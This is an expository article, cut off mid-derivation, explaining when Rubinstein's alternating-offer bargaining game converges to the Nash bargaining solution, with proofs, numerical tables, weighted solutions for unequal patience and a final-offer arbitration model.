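# When Rubinstein's alternating-offer bargaining gives the Nash bargaining solution

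## The two theories of bargaining and what it means for them to agree

In economics, bargaining theory studies how two parties divide a gain they can have only by agreeing. In the standard example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise neither gets anything. A firm and a union negotiating a wage are in much the same position, as are a buyer and a seller with nobody else to deal with. Two theories give a definite answer for how much each party gets. John Nash's theory, from 1950, derives the split from a list of properties that a reasonable solution should have. Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982, derives it from a game in which the parties trade offers and counter-offers. Under certain conditions, the two theories lead to the same split.

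For a long time economists doubted that any theory could give an answer. Every split of the $100 leaves both people at least as well off as no deal, and once they have settled on one, neither can do better without the other doing worse. Self-interest therefore rules out little except leaving part of the $100 unclaimed. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, explained the difficulty by counting equations. Two traders without competitors exchange an amount x of one good for an amount y of another, and they keep revising the bargain as long as some change suits them both. The requirement that no such change remains gives one equation in two unknowns. Its solutions form a curve, which he named the contract curve, and he thought that only competition or ethical motives could settle the traders on one point of it. He concluded, "Contract without competition is indeterminate." According to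 the survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists for years explained the outcome by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, attributed it to psychological traits outside their model.

### Nash's axioms and the product they imply

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) leaves out the psychology of bargaining by assuming that the two bargainers are highly rational, know each other's tastes fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". That leaves their preferences, including their preferences over gambles. Nash represented these with the kind of utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern had introduced, in which the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. These utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying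 them all by a positive constant and adding any constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives numbers that describe the same preferences.

A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs (u1, u2) that the parties can reach by agreeing, together with the disagreement point (d1, d2), the pair they get if they do not agree. In Osborne's modern statement for graduate students, *ECO2030* (2018), the set is closed, bounded and convex, and at least one pair in it is better for both parties than disagreement. Convexity means that if the parties can reach two pairs, they can also reach every pair on the straight line between them. Nash ensured this by letting the parties agree on lotteries. The frontier is the outer edge of the set, where neither party can gain without the other losing. If two people are dividing $100 and each person's utility is the money they get, the frontier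 is the line u1 + u2 = 100 and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The modeller chooses which real event the disagreement point represents, such as a strike or a final collapse of the talks.

Nash looked for a rule that picks one pair from every such problem. He wanted it to have four properties, now known as his axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks a pair when some other reachable pair is better for both parties.
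- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the two parties change places, both get the same utility. Nash took this to express their equal skill.
- Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of one party's utility changes that party's number to match, and the actual agreement stays as it was.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: suppose the rule picks a certain pair from a large set, and the set then shrinks without losing that pair, while the disagreement point stays put. The rule still picks the same pair.

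The last of these axioms needs the most defence. Nash argued that if two people would settle on some bargain when every possibility is open, they should be willing to promise each other in advance to ignore some of the other possibilities. They would then face the smaller set with no reason to choose differently. But a party that loses the outcomes it liked best has arguably lost some of its claim as well, and the rival solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 gives up the axiom for roughly that reason.

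The only rule with all four properties is the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the pair that maximises (u1 - d1)(u2 - d2), the product of the two gains over disagreement, among the pairs that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the maximising pair is (1, 1). The whole set must then lie on or below the line u1 + u2 = 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and any point above the line could push the product over 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric region that also lies on or below the line. Efficiency and symmetry give (1, 1) as the solution for the larger region, and independence of irrelevant alternatives then gives the same solution for the original set.

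Nash's own illustration has two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money.

| Object | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | no |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | yes |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | yes |
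| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | no |

In the trade that solves the problem, Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56. If he gave up the box as well as the ball, they would be 8 and 6, for a product of 48, and if Jack kept the knife, 6 and 7, for 42. The figures 12 and 5 do not mean that Bill came out ahead, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten makes the gains 12 and 50 and every product ten times as large, so the same trade still has the largest product. The solution can be checked by eye only when the parties can pay each other in money and each values it in proportion to the amount. Both then make the same money profit, which is $50 each for the $100.

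The weighted Nash solution maximises (u1 - d1)^a1 (u2 - d2)^a2, where the exponents a1 and a2 are the bargaining weights, usually scaled to sum to 1. With $100 to divide and utility equal to money, party 1 gets 100 times a1, so a weight of 0.7 means $70. The weighted solution drops the symmetry axiom. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out which solutions satisfy all the other axioms and showed that replicating the parties in symmetric bargaining produces the weighted solutions. If two people with party 1's interests bargain with one who has party 2's, the symmetric product contains party 1's gain twice, giving weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

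The axioms cannot determine the weights. Anbarci and Sun (2012) credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing the weighted solutions in 1972. In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun point out that both that work and Kalai's describe the whole family of solutions, with no parameter to single out one member. An economist who uses a weight of 0.7 in a model therefore needs some other reason for choosing it, which an explicit account of how the parties negotiate might provide.

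### The alternating-offer game

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, specified a bargaining procedure, which Nash's axioms leave out. At time 0, party 1 proposes a split. If party 2 accepts, they carry it out and the game ends. If party 2 rejects it, a delay of length tau passes and party 2 makes a proposal, which party 1 can accept or reject, and so on in turn. A rejected offer no longer binds the party that made it. There is no final round, so the two could keep rejecting offers forever, in which case neither gets anything.

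Impatience is the parties' only reason to settle in this game. Each round of delay multiplies party i's payoff by the discount factor delta_i = exp(-r_i tau), where r_i is its discount rate. The loss from one round can be small. At a rate of 5% a year and one month between offers, the factor is about 0.996, so $50 next month is worth $49.79 today. Binmore and colleagues quote the economist John Cross as remarking that if the date of a deal made no difference to the parties, it would make no difference whether they reached one at all.

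These rules alone do not determine the split. Suppose party 1 plans to reject anything under $90 in every round, and party 2 plans always to give it $90. Each plan is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium (a separate idea of Nash's from his bargaining solution). The same construction works for $60 or $20, which leaves the split indeterminate, as it was for Edgeworth. But suppose party 2 offers $89.90 when its turn to propose comes. If party 1 refuses, the most it can expect is $90 a month later, which is worth $89.63 now, so it would do better to accept the offer than to carry out its threat.

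Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes plans like this because it requires the strategies to be best replies at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches if everyone follows the plan. The case for using it here rests on Thomas Schelling's doubt, raised in 1960, that real negotiators can often bind themselves to a final position. When they can, subgame-perfect equilibrium is the wrong concept, and Binmore and colleagues grant that take-it-or-leave-it threats are then "overwhelmingly important".

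If the game had a fixed last round, one could find the equilibrium by working backwards. In the last round the responder gains nothing by refusing, so the proposer can take the full $100. One round earlier, the proposer must leave the other party $100 discounted by one round, and so on back to the start. Rubinstein's game has no last round, so he had to argue differently. Under the conditions he placed on the parties' preferences, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. In that equilibrium the parties agree at once, and the proposer offers just enough that the other party gains nothing by refusing and waiting. The first proposer ends up slightly ahead because the other party would have to wait to make a counteroffer.

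### The result, and how to read it

If both parties have the same discount rate, the division in Rubinstein's alternating-offer game approaches the symmetric Nash bargaining solution as the time between offers goes to zero. The Nash product uses the utilities that the discount factors multiply, and the disagreement point is the payoff from never agreeing. If one party is more patient, the limit is a weighted Nash solution that favours that party.

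In a parallel version, the players don't mind waiting, but each rejection carries a small chance that some outside event will end the talks for good. In Osborne's example, two people bargain over the proceeds of an invention that somebody else may invent first. As the chance of breakdown goes to zero, the division again approaches the Nash solution, but here the breakdown payoffs are the disagreement point and the utilities reflect attitudes to risk, as in Nash's original paper.

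With any actual delay between offers, the game's division is close to the Nash solution but not equal to it. Suppose two parties split $100, value money in proportion and share a discount factor of 0.9. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, but the first proposer in the game gets $52.63. With monthly offers and a discount rate of 5% a year, the first proposer gets $50.10, and the ten-cent difference wouldn't matter in most applications. Binmore and colleagues give two reasons in their survey for looking at very short delays. The advantage of going first disappears as the delay shrinks, so the modeller need not decide who does. A long fixed delay is also implausible, because a party that has just refused an offer is unlikely to wait for a timetable before replying. The limit as delays shrink to zero still differs from a game in which the parties don't mind delay. In that game neither party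 would have any reason to settle today, and the argument that singles out one division would fail.

"Symmetric" also needs care, because the same outcome can be symmetric under one choice of utilities and not under another. Suppose party 1 values x dollars at time t at x exp(-rt), and party 2 values y dollars at y exp(-2rt), so party 2 looks twice as impatient. Taking the square root of party 2's utilities gives sqrt(y) exp(-rt). This preserves their order, so they still describe the same choices between sums and dates, but now both parties discount at the rate r. The limit of the game is the weighted solution with weights 2/3 and 1/3 under the first description and the symmetric solution, which maximises x sqrt(y), under the second, but party 1 gets $66.67 either way. Binmore and colleagues make the general point that one can always choose utilities that make the outcome symmetric. "Equal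 bargaining power" therefore means equal weights for particular utilities, and the phrase has no definite meaning unless those utilities are stated. In the breakdown version, one can't take square roots in this way, because that would change what a person's utilities imply about gambles.

### How the result came about

The textbook *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) dates the formal theory of bargaining to Nash's work in the early 1950s. Nash also proposed supporting axioms with a game. His RAND Corporation paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the journal version three years later, he called the two approaches complementary and wrote that "each helps to justify and clarify the other" (quoted in Serrano, 2004, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*). Economists now use the term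 "Nash programme" for the search for games whose equilibria reproduce axiomatic solutions.

In Nash's own game, which is much simpler than Rubinstein's, both parties name a final demand at the same moment. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. If not, both get their disagreement payoffs. Every point on the frontier that leaves neither party worse off than disagreement is an equilibrium, so Nash made the parties slightly unsure whether demands near the frontier were compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, any equilibrium in which they have some chance of agreeing approaches the Nash solution. Few found this convincing. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, quoted by Anbarci and Sun, called it a "completely artificial mathematical escape". The game also requires demands that nobody can take back, the kind of commitment that Schelling doubted.

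Ingolf Stahl studied alternating offers before Rubinstein did, in work from 1967 and a 1972 book. He reasoned backwards from a deadline. For games without one, he assumed that preferences shift over time so that, in some critical period, one party would rather yield than continue, whatever happens next. He then reasoned backwards from that period. Rubinstein's analysis needed no deadline. The connection with Nash's product followed soon after. The 1989 survey credits the limit theorem for the breakdown version to Ken Binmore and mentions related work by Andrew McLennan and Hervé Moulin from 1982.

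*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) brought these ideas to applied economists. It treats impatience and breakdown risk as two separate models, shows that each leads to a Nash solution with its own utilities and its own disagreement point, and presents the results as a guide to using the solution in economic models. Anbarci and Sun describe the paper as the catalyst for the rapid spread of weighted Nash solutions, above all in the economics of search, which studies markets where workers and firms, or buyers and sellers, need time to find each other.

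Writers disagree about how much support a game lends to a set of axioms. Serrano points out that support of a sort is too easy to get. For any solution, one can write a game in which the parties get what the solution prescribes if they all agree to it and something bad if they do not, and we learn nothing from the fact that this game yields the solution. Rubinstein's game escapes this objection because its rules involve only offers, replies and delays, not utilities or their products. Serrano is still reluctant to call such a result a "foundation" for the Nash solution, as other writers do, because the details of a particular game are seldom robust enough to deserve the word. He thinks it fits the axioms better. Binmore and his co-authors have a more practical use in mind in their 1989 survey. A realistic model of negotiation is often too cumbersome to put inside a larger economic model,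 where the Nash product fits in one line. But the product does not specify which utilities, disagreement point and weights to put into it, so they use the game to choose them.

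## Solving the game with equally patient parties and taking the limit

The game must be solved before it can be used to choose the inputs of a Nash product. In the simplest case, two parties divide a sum of 1, value money in proportion to the amount and have the same discount factor, delta. If they never agree, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). A similar method works for unequal discount rates, which lead to unequal weights in the Nash product.

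### The two indifference equations

Suppose each party makes the same proposal every time its turn comes. Let x be party 1's share under its own proposal, and y its share under party 2's proposal. Party 2's shares are then 1 - x and 1 - y.

When party 1 offers 1 - x, party 2 can take it, or it can refuse, wait a round and get 1 - y from its own proposal. Waiting is worth delta(1 - y) today. Party 2 would refuse anything less than that, and anything more would be a gift, so party 1 offers exactly this amount:

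1 - x = delta (1 - y)

Party 2 reasons the same way when it proposes. Party 1 could refuse and get x a round later, so party 2 offers it the discounted value of x:

y = delta x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 - x = delta - delta^2 x, so x = (1 - delta)/(1 - delta^2) = 1/(1 + delta) and y = delta/(1 + delta). With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other party gets 0.474. With a factor of 0.99, they get 0.5025 and 0.4975.

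A strategy also has to specify a reply to every offer the other party might make. Here, each party accepts any share of at least y and refuses anything lower. These strategies form an equilibrium. For example, suppose delta = 0.9 and party 1 asks for 0.6. Party 2 refuses the remaining 0.4, because it can get 0.526 a round later, which is worth 0.474 now. Party 1 then gets 0.474 a round later, which is worth 0.426 now, less than the 0.526 it could have had immediately. If party 1 asks for less than 0.526, party 2 accepts and party 1 loses the difference. The same check works after any history of refusals, so the strategies are subgame-perfect. Checking single departures is enough because, with discounting, a series of departures can't make a party better off if no single departure does.

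In equilibrium, party 2 accepts an offer of exactly 0.474, even though refusing would leave it equally well off. If it refused 0.474 and accepted anything higher, party 1 would want to offer the smallest amount above 0.474. No such amount exists if the parties can divide the sum as finely as they like, so party 1 would have no best offer and those strategies could not be an equilibrium.

In equilibrium the parties agree at once, because a round of delay would reduce the value of the sum from 1 to delta. The potential loss from delay still determines the split, since the proposer only has to offer what the other party would get by waiting and keeps the whole 1 - delta saved. With delta = 0.9, a refusal would lead to payoffs worth 0.426 to party 1 and 0.474 to party 2 today. Party 1 therefore offers party 2 0.474 and keeps its own 0.426 plus the 0.1 saved, for a total of 0.526. Party 1 can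 do this only because it knows exactly what party 2 would accept.

The advantage of proposing first is small because the responder would propose in the next round and could keep the saving from agreeing then rather than later. The first proposer's share exceeds one half by (1 - delta)/(2(1 + delta)). When delta is close to 1, this is about a quarter of 1 - delta, the fraction of a payoff lost to one round of delay.

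### Why there is no other equilibrium

The two equations find only stationary equilibria, in which the parties repeat the same plans whatever has happened. There might be other equilibria, for example one in which party 2 becomes tougher after a greedy demand. Some authors exclude these. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify, because a strategy also includes what the parties expect of each other after an unplanned move. Suppose party 1's strategy is to offer an equal split, but party 1 has demanded 60% in every round so far. Stationarity requires party 2 to keep expecting an equal split next time.

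Rubinstein's proof covers non-stationary strategies, but it is difficult. Rasmusen (2001), in his notes on the article, attributes the difficulty to the proof's generality, since it allows for any bargaining costs that satisfy five assumptions. Shaked and Sutton (1984) give a shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which is about a firm that can switch between rival workers with some friction. The 1989 survey uses this proof because it is easy to adapt to other versions of the game.

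The proof allows for many equilibria and bounds what the proposer can get in any of them. Let M be the proposer's highest equilibrium payoff and m the lowest (strictly, the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound). The parties are equally placed and there is no last round, so a refusal leads to the same game with the roles reversed. M and m therefore apply to whoever is proposing, in every round.

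1. A responder that refuses will propose in the next round and get at most M, which is worth delta M now. It therefore accepts any offer above delta M. The proposer can get as close as it likes to 1 - delta M, so m is at least 1 - delta M.
2. A responder that refuses will get at least m in the next round, so it never accepts less than delta m now. If it accepts the offer, the proposer gets at most 1 - delta m. If it refuses, the whole sum is worth only delta today and the responder still gets at least delta m of it, which leaves the proposer with even less. So M is at most 1 - delta m.
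3. Putting the bound on M into the bound on m gives m ≥ 1 - delta(1 - delta m), which rearranges to m ≥ 1/(1 + delta). It follows that M ≤ 1 - delta/(1 + delta), which is also 1/(1 + delta).

The proposer's lowest equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 1/(1 + delta) and its highest is at most 1/(1 + delta), so the proposer gets exactly this amount in every equilibrium. This also rules out delay. If party 2 refused party 1's opening offer, party 1 would get at most delta/(1 + delta) in the next round, worth delta^2/(1 + delta) now, which is less than the 1/(1 + delta) it gets in every equilibrium. The responder must therefore accept the proposer's equilibrium offer immediately after any history, which leaves only the stationary strategies.

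One can also apply the inequalities alternately to narrow the bounds. Nobody can get more than 1, so M is at most 1. With delta = 0.9, m is then at least 0.1, so M is at most 0.91, so m is at least 0.181. Repeating these steps brings both bounds towards 0.526. Working backwards from the last round of a game with a deadline gives the same numbers. The table shows the first proposer's equilibrium share for various deadlines, when both parties get nothing after the last refusal.

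| Rounds allowed | First proposer's share (delta = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 11 | 0.691 |
| 50 | 0.524 |
| 51 | 0.529 |
| No deadline | 0.526 |

When the deadline is near, the party that makes the last proposal gets most of the sum. This is party 1 if the number of rounds is odd and party 2 if it is even. This advantage fades as the deadline moves further away. Binmore and colleagues describe Binmore's 1985 geometric construction, which shows that if the game without a deadline has a single equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of the games with deadlines converge to it.

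### Why the limit is the Nash solution

As the time between offers goes to zero, delta goes to 1 and the first proposer's share, 1/(1 + delta), goes to one half. This equal split is the Nash bargaining solution here, but the match is weak evidence of a connection because any theory that treats the parties alike would divide the sum equally. A better test needs parties with different utilities, so that the frontier is no longer a symmetric line.

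Let f(u1) be the most utility party 2 can have when party 1 has u1. The frontier is then the curve u2 = f(u1). It slopes down, and because the set of reachable pairs is convex, it is either straight or bulges outward. The disagreement point is still (0, 0), and the parties still have the same discount factor. Let a be party 1's utility from its own proposal and b its utility from party 2's proposal. The indifference equations are then

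b = delta a and f(a) = delta f(b).

The Nash product of party 1's proposal is a times f(a). Replacing f(a) by delta f(b) gives a times delta f(b). Since a times delta is b, this equals b times f(b), the Nash product of party 2's proposal. The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product for any discount factor and any curvature of the frontier.

Along the frontier, the product rises from zero, where party 1 gets nothing, to a single peak at the Nash solution, then falls back to zero, where party 2 gets nothing. The two proposals are different points with the same product, so they lie on opposite sides of the peak, with the Nash solution between them. The gap between them, measured in party 1's utility, is a - b = (1 - delta)a, which goes to zero as delta goes to 1. Both proposals therefore converge to the Nash solution.

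The same argument limits the Nash solution's error when there is some delay between offers. If party 1 proposes first, its Nash utility is between delta a and a, and party 2's is between f(a) and f(a)/delta. Using the Nash solution instead of solving the game therefore misstates each party's utility by at most about one round's discounting. With monthly offers and a discount rate of 5% a year, this is about 0.4%.

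Osborne illustrates the argument with a diagram. The pairs of utilities with a given Nash product form a hyperbola, a curve that approaches the two axes through the disagreement point without reaching them. Higher products give hyperbolas further out, and the Nash solution is the point where one of them just touches the frontier. Any hyperbola slightly further in crosses the frontier twice. The two equilibrium proposals are the crossings of one such hyperbola, and party 1 proposes the one that is better for party 1. As rounds get shorter, this hyperbola moves outward and the two crossings converge to the point of contact.

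The parties' impatience is related to the product of their gains because discounting reduces utility proportionally. Moving from party 1's proposal to party 2's reduces party 1's utility by the fraction 1 - delta, and moving the other way reduces party 2's utility by the same fraction. At the Nash solution, a small move along the frontier raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's, so no such move raises the product. The argument would fail if delay reduced each party's payoff by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage.

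Osborne's version of the proof uses the risk of breakdown instead of impatience. If a refusal ends the talks with probability alpha and leaves the parties with payoffs b1 and b2, each responder's gain over its breakdown payoff is 1 - alpha times the gain it would get from its own proposal. These equations have the same form as before, with 1 - alpha in place of delta and gains measured from (b1, b2). Multiplying them together again shows that the product of the two parties' gains is the same under both proposals.

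The uniqueness result also holds when the frontier is curved. The indifference equations combine into f(a) = delta f(delta a). As a rises, the left side falls faster than the right, because the frontier is at least as steep at a as at delta a, and the right side's slope is delta squared times the frontier's slope at delta a. The two sides are therefore equal at only one value of a. Binmore and colleagues note that concave utility functions are enough for this. Rubinstein's condition is that the more a party stands to get, the more compensation it needs for a round's delay.

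The proof from Shaked and Sutton needs separate bounds for each party, because the two no longer get the same payoff when they propose. Let m1 be party 1's lowest equilibrium payoff as proposer and M2 party 2's highest. Party 1 never has to leave party 2 more than delta M2, so f(m1) is at most delta M2. Party 2 always has to leave party 1 at least delta m1, so M2 is at most f(delta m1). Together these inequalities give f(m1) ≤ delta f(delta m1), which holds only if m1 is at least a. But a is an equilibrium payoff for party 1 as proposer, so m1 equals a. The other bounds follow in the same way.

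### A case with a curved frontier

Suppose that party 1's utility from a share x is sqrt(x), while party 2's utility is still its own share, 1 - x. If delta is 0.9, party 1 would accept as little as 81 cents now instead of a dollar next round, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. Party 2 would need at least 90 cents. Both parties have the same discount factor for utility, but party 1 would give up more money to avoid a round of delay.

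The Nash solution maximises sqrt(x)(1 - x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 - x = 2x, so party 1 should get one third.

In the game, let x and y again be party 1's shares under the two proposals. Party 1 is indifferent between accepting and refusing when sqrt(y) = delta sqrt(x), which means y = delta^2 x. Party 2 is indifferent when 1 - x = delta(1 - y). Substituting for y gives 1 - x = delta - delta^3 x, so

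x = (1 - delta)/(1 - delta^3) = 1/(1 + delta + delta^2).

| Discount factor | Party 1's share if it proposes | Party 1's share if party 2 proposes | Nash product of party 1's proposal | Nash product of party 2's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.3240 | 0.3240 |
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.299 | 0.3833 | 0.3833 |
| 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.3849 | 0.3849 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3849 | 0.3849 |

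When delta = 0.9, party 1's proposal gives a product of √0.3690 × 0.6310 = 0.6075 × 0.6310 = 0.3833. Party 2's proposal also gives 0.5467 × 0.7011 = 0.3833. The products for delta = 0.99 and for the limit differ only in the fifth decimal place, although the shares differ in the third. The product hardly changes near its maximum, so finding the maximum numerically requires more precision in the product than in the shares.

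The equal split under the straight frontier was therefore a special case. With the square root, the game's division moves away from one half and, in the limit, matches Nash's formula exactly. The table also shows that the first proposer's advantage can be large when rounds are long. With a discount factor of 0.5, party 1 gets four times as much by proposing first as by proposing second, and neither share is close to the limit of one third.

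### Exact links when rounds take time

The results so far connect the game to the Nash solution of the original problem only in the limit. Some exact links also hold for rounds of any length, but each requires changing the problem or the game.

Houba (2005), in *Stochastic Orders of Proposing Players in Bargaining*, changes the problem. Suppose again that the parties divide a sum of 1 and that each party's utility is proportional to its share. Let s1 be party 1's share when it proposes, and s2 be party 2's share when it proposes. With delta = 0.9, both are 0.526. They can add up to more than 1 because they belong to different proposals, and the parties carry out only one.

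Each proposer can keep whatever remains after matching the other's value of waiting, so s1 ≤ 1 - delta s2 and s2 ≤ 1 - delta s1. The pairs that satisfy both constraints form a larger set than the original, whose frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With delta = 0.9, the new frontier has the same endpoints but bends outward to a corner at (0.526, 0.526). The product s1 s2 is highest at that corner, where it is 0.277, compared with a maximum of 0.25 on the original line. The pair of equilibrium proposals is therefore the exact Nash solution of the enlarged problem.

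Houba proves that this works for any concave frontier, and with a weighted product when the discount rates differ. The construction also gives another proof of the limit result. As delta goes to 1, both constraints become s1 + s2 ≤ 1 and the enlarged set shrinks back to the original one. The Maximum Theorem implies that the maximiser moves continuously as the set changes, so the equilibrium proposals approach the ordinary Nash solution. However, the construction doesn't justify using the ordinary Nash product for a slow negotiation, because one can't draw the enlarged set without knowing delta and the order of offers.

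Another way to get an exact result is to let the parties bid for the right to move first. According to *On Equilibria of N-seller and N-buyer Bargaining Games* (2015), party 1's share is then (1 - delta_2)/(2 - delta_1 - delta_2), which equals one half for any common discount factor. Bidding removes the first proposer's advantage, so the result doesn't require short rounds.

Yildiz's *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* gets Rubinstein's outcome from a game with only three dates. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the parties' offers, not a compromise between them. In the United States, public-sector employers and unions often settle disputes this way, as do baseball teams and players who disagree about salaries. In the model, party 1 submits an offer at date 0. Party 2 either accepts it or submits a counteroffer at date 1, which party 1 can accept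 or refuse. If party 1 refuses, the arbitrator chooses the offer with the larger Nash product at date 2. Each date of delay multiplies the parties' payoffs by delta.

With a sum of 1 and utility equal to money, the arbitrator picks the offer closer to an equal split. Suppose party 1 has asked for a share x0 of more than one half. Party 2 can then make either of two counteroffers that party 1 will accept. It can offer party 1 delta x0, which is what waiting for the arbitrator to choose x0 is worth to party 1. Or it can offer party 1 a share of 1 - x0. This is as far from one half as x0 is, and the arbitrator chooses the later offer in a tie, so party 1 gains nothing by holding out. Party 2 makes the lower of these two offers.

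The first amount rises with x0 and the second falls, so party 1 faces the best counteroffer when they are equal. This happens at x0 = 1/(1 + delta), Rubinstein's share. With delta = 0.9, party 1 asks for 0.526, and party 2 accepts 0.474 because a counteroffer would bring it 0.526 one date later, which is worth the same. If party 1 asked for 0.6, party 2 would refuse and offer 0.4. Party 2 would then get 0.6, worth 0.54 at date 0, and party 1 would get 0.4, worth 0.36. If party 1 asked for 0.5, party 2 would accept, and party 1 would get 0.026 less than it could have.

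The model works for curved frontiers because Rubinstein's two proposals have equal products, so they lie at the two points where the same hyperbola crosses the frontier. If party 1 demands one of these points, the other is the lowest counteroffer that the arbitrator would find at least as good. In the square-root example with delta = 0.9, party 1 would open by asking for 0.369. If party 2 refused, it would counter with 0.299, which the arbitrator would find equally good.

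The reasoning is quite different from that in Rubinstein's game, though, where a refused offer has no effect on what happens afterwards. Here, party 1's opening offer stays with the arbitrator and changes what party 2 can propose. The order of the offers also matters, because if the parties submitted them simultaneously, both would offer the Nash solution itself, a result Yildiz takes from a 1979 article by Vincent Crawford. The parties must also be free to settle before the arbitrator rules, which is common in practice. In Major League Baseball, they settle in about 80% of the cases submitted.

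Yildiz suggests the scheme as a way to impose a deadline without changing the outcome. As the table of deadlines showed, a short deadline with nothing after it gives most of the sum to the party that proposes last. An arbitrator who follows the Nash product removes this distortion, however short the deadline. The result also holds if the parties can bargain for as long as they like and the one that has just refused an offer may file for arbitration, because filing is worth exactly as much as continuing to bargain.

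The arbitration model supports the Nash solution less strongly than Rubinstein's game does, because its rules already include the Nash product. The arbitrator would also have to know both parties' utilities to compare the products, unless each party's utility is proportional to the money it receives.

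## Setting the weights when one party is more patient

Negotiating parties often discount at different rates. Suppose two parties must agree on how to split a $100 payment before either receives any of it. Party 1 can borrow at 5% a year and party 2 at 10%, so waiting costs party 2 twice as much for each dollar it expects to get. The alternating-offer game then gives party 1 the larger share. As the time between offers goes to zero, the division approaches a weighted Nash solution, and the ratio of the two discount rates determines the weights.

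### Solving the game with two discount rates

The method is the same as for equally patient parties, except that each party applies its own discount factor when it considers an offer. With x and y again as party 1's shares of a sum of 1 under its own proposal and party 2's, the indifference equations are

1 - x = delta_2 (1 - y)

y = delta_1 x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

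x = (1 - delta_2)/(1 - delta_1 delta_2).

With equal discount factors, this reduces to 1/(1 + delta). The equilibrium is still unique, by the same argument from upper and lower bounds.

For a short round of length tau, 1 - exp(-r tau) is close to r tau, so the numerator is close to r2 tau and the denominator to (r1 + r2) tau. Tau cancels, and party 1's share tends to r2/(r1 + r2) as rounds get shorter. If r1 is 5% and r2 is 10%, this limit is 2/3.

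| Time between offers | delta_1 | delta_2 | Party 1's share if it proposes first | Party 1's share if party 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9512 | 0.9048 | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| One month | 0.9958 | 0.9917 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Even with a year between offers, the order of proposals matters much less than the difference in patience. Proposing first gives party 1 about 3 cents more of each dollar, while its lower discount rate gives it about 17 cents more.

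In the limit, delay costs both parties the same amount of money. Party 1 loses 5% of its $66.67 per year of delay and party 2 loses 10% of its $33.33, which is $3.33 each. If they were about to split the $100 equally, delay would cost party 2 $5 a year and party 1 only $2.50, so party 1 could refuse and ask for more. The two losses are equal for rounds of any length, because the indifference equations make (1 - delta_1)x and (1 - delta_2)(1 - y) both equal to x - y.

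Being more patient never hurts a party in this game, and this result can be stated without choosing a utility function. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues compare two possible sets of preferences for party 1. The first set is at least as patient as the second if, whenever party 1 would be indifferent under the second between a sum now and a larger sum next round, it would either be indifferent or prefer to wait under the first. Party 1 then gets at least as much in equilibrium under the first set as under the second.

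The limiting division depends on the ratio of the parties' discount rates as they fall, so it is not enough to say, as economists sometimes do, that both parties become perfectly patient. If both discount factors are 0.999 and party 1 proposes first, its share is 0.500. If party 1's factor rises to 0.9999, its share rises to 0.909. If party 2's factor then rises to 0.9999 as well, party 1's share falls back to 0.500. Repeating these steps would bring both factors ever closer to 1 without the share converging. Shortening the rounds keeps the ratio constant because it reduces r1 tau and r2 tau in the same proportion. A general fall in interest rates may change it. If both firms' borrowing rates fell by four percentage points, to 1% and 6%, both would be more patient, but party 1's limiting share would rise from 0.667 to 0.857.

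### Deriving the weights for any frontier

The share r2/(r1 + r2) applies when both parties value money in proportion to the amount. For other utilities, let the frontier be u2 = f(u1), with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Let p be party 1's utility from its own proposal and q its utility from party 2's. The indifference equations are

q = delta_1 p and f(p) = delta_2 f(q).

With equal discount factors, the two proposals had the same Nash product. With unequal factors they do not, but they have the same weighted product if the weights are right. Moving from party 1's proposal to party 2's multiplies party 1's utility by delta_1 and divides party 2's by delta_2. The weighted product therefore changes by a factor of delta_1^a1/delta_2^a2. This factor is 1 when

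a1 r1 = a2 r2,

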